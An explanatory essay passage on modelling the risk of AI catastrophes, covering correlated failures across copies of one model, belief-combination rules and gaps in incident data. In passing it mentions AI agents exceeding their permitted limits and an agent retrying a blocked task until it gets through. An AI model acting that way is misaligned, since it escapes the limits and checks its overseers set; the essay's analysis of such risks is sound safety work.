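A company with heavy traffic can quickly find out whether a fix worked. Suppose agents exceeded their limits once in 100,000 runs before the fix. At a million runs a day, that would be ten incidents a day, so even one day without any would be strong evidence of an improvement, as long as the company is still looking for them as hard as before. Researchers can also replay the old incident against the new safeguards. Neither method works well for failures so rare that they have happened once or never, and those failures matter most to the risk of a catastrophe.

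A change in safeguards can also undermine an assumption elsewhere in a risk model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts, who mostly agreed that modellers should revise a model when the evidence changes, and not only on fixed dates. A much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack would be a reason to revise it. Modellers would first need to list the assumptions behind each number, so that they can tell which assumptions an event has overturned.

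### A million copies

A million runs of one AI model are less independent than the records of separate plants, because every copy has the same faults. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) raises this concern about robots that use the same trained model at different sites.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much information is lost. If any two of n runs have a correlation of ρ, the record is worth about this many independent runs:

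**effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

A million runs with a correlation ρ of 0.001 are equivalent to about 1,000 independent runs. A hundred million runs would also be equivalent to only about 1,000, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. As a rough guide, a million runs without a failure would rule out failure rates above 3 in 1,000, instead of the 3 in a million they would rule out if they were independent.

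Even a correlation of 0.001 between runs is a strong assumption when failures are rare. Suppose each run has a 1 in a million chance of failing. With that correlation, if one run fails, the chance that any other given run also fails is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher. This is plausible if both runs use the same broken test environment, but much less so if one is booking a flight and the other is translating a letter. To estimate the correlation, analysts would have to measure how often failures occur together, because it can't be worked out from the number of runs.

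Studies of AI-written software show that shared failures are common. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. Programs written by different models shared fewer failures, especially when the models were strong, but still more than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested an old idea from safety engineering, having several programs written separately so that one catches another's mistakes. Among programs that agents wrote in Pascal, Python and Rust, it found 81 pairs in different languages that failed on exactly the same inputs. Switching to a different agent didn't remove the problem either. Both studies looked at bugs in programs rather than agents exceeding their limits, so they don't give a value of ρ for accidents.

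One advantage of shared faults is that a developer who finds a fault in one copy can fix it in all of them. The formula also suggests that, if runs fail together because they face the same situation, a thousand runs in each of a thousand situations provide far more evidence than a million runs in one. A company could therefore report how many kinds of task and environment its record covers, as well as the number of runs.

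Correlation also affects how severe accidents are. If a thousand agents fail in the same hour, they could overwhelm the people who have to respond, whereas the same failures on separate days may cause a thousand small incidents. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a model that includes only the average leaves out this difference in severity.

### One number or three

So many of the assumptions are uncertain that one can reasonably ask whether anyone should state a probability of catastrophe at all. Lohn instead separates evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, as with the die. The implied probability is the evidence for a catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it.

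One expert who answers 25% could then mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, while another could mean 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. The first thinks they understand the risk, and the second knows almost nothing about it. A survey that asked only for probabilities would show them agreeing, even though a good record of one step should change the second expert's answer much more.

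Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Lohn shows that the result depends on what the rest of their confidence represents, and on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Dempster's rule discards the conflict between the experts and rescales what is left, and Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance:

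| The remaining 85% and 80% are | Rule | Belief (evidence for) | Plausibility (everything except evidence against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they had read the same papers and had no ignorance, the method that Lohn recommends for shared evidence would give about 17%. Estimates of 15% and 20% can therefore combine to give anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on the method.

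The rules can also give absurd results, as Lohn acknowledges. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor excluded. Lohn adds that experts have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities, and would still be putting numbers on something nobody can measure.

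*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping probabilities. Numbers let people compare risks, break a risk into parts and state how confident they are. They also make mistakes easier to detect. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to refute, but a forecast of a tenfold increase looks wrong if losses stay flat. Regulators also need numbers to set limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

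Touzet and colleagues also warn that people trust precise figures too readily, and that simple statistics often assume trials are independent and alike. Someone whose first 100 phishing attempts fail may learn from them and succeed on the 101st. An agent that keeps retrying a blocked task could do the same, so a hundred harmless attempts are weaker evidence about the next one than they appear.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Lohn's criticism applies most strongly to a single figure for the whole catastrophe, while calculating how much one settled step narrows the total requires numbers for the parts. An expert could give a range for each step and say whether it comes from a count, an experiment or a guess. Lohn would still object that a fitted curve implies a shape the evidence rarely justifies. This is a problem in the tails, where an accident can change two curves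 with the same average very differently.

### What modellers say they lack

Lohn and Murray both helped write the workshop report, which lists what would make risk models more reliable. Most basically, the models lack data on outcomes. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models have never happened, and Jackson and colleagues note that near misses are poorly documented. Incident databases often record an event but not which tools the AI system used or how much it contributed.

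Modellers also lack a good way to handle correlated steps. A model with five factors has 10 pairs that could be correlated, and one with ten factors has 45. Most current models assume no correlations, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Estimating every correlation would add guesses whose uncertainty could cancel out the benefit, so several participants doubted that more detailed models would be more accurate with the data available today.

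Modellers also can't list every way a harm could happen, so a model's total may be a lower bound. A lower bound is still useful for deciding which safeguard to build first, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

Participants expected the field to need several models with different structures. If the models give similar results, people can be more confident in those results, unless the models share a mistaken assumption. Even models that give different estimates of a risk may rank the possible safeguards in the same order, which is often all that a decision requires.

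In the meantime, researchers can test individual steps, as the trial of novices doing laboratory work did for one step towards an engineered epidemic. For accidents, the workshop participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, an independent channel created because companies were reluctant to give data directly to regulators. A similar channel for AI would help modellers most if its reports recorded how far each near miss got and what stopped it, because those details would help estimate the later steps, which have the fewest counts.
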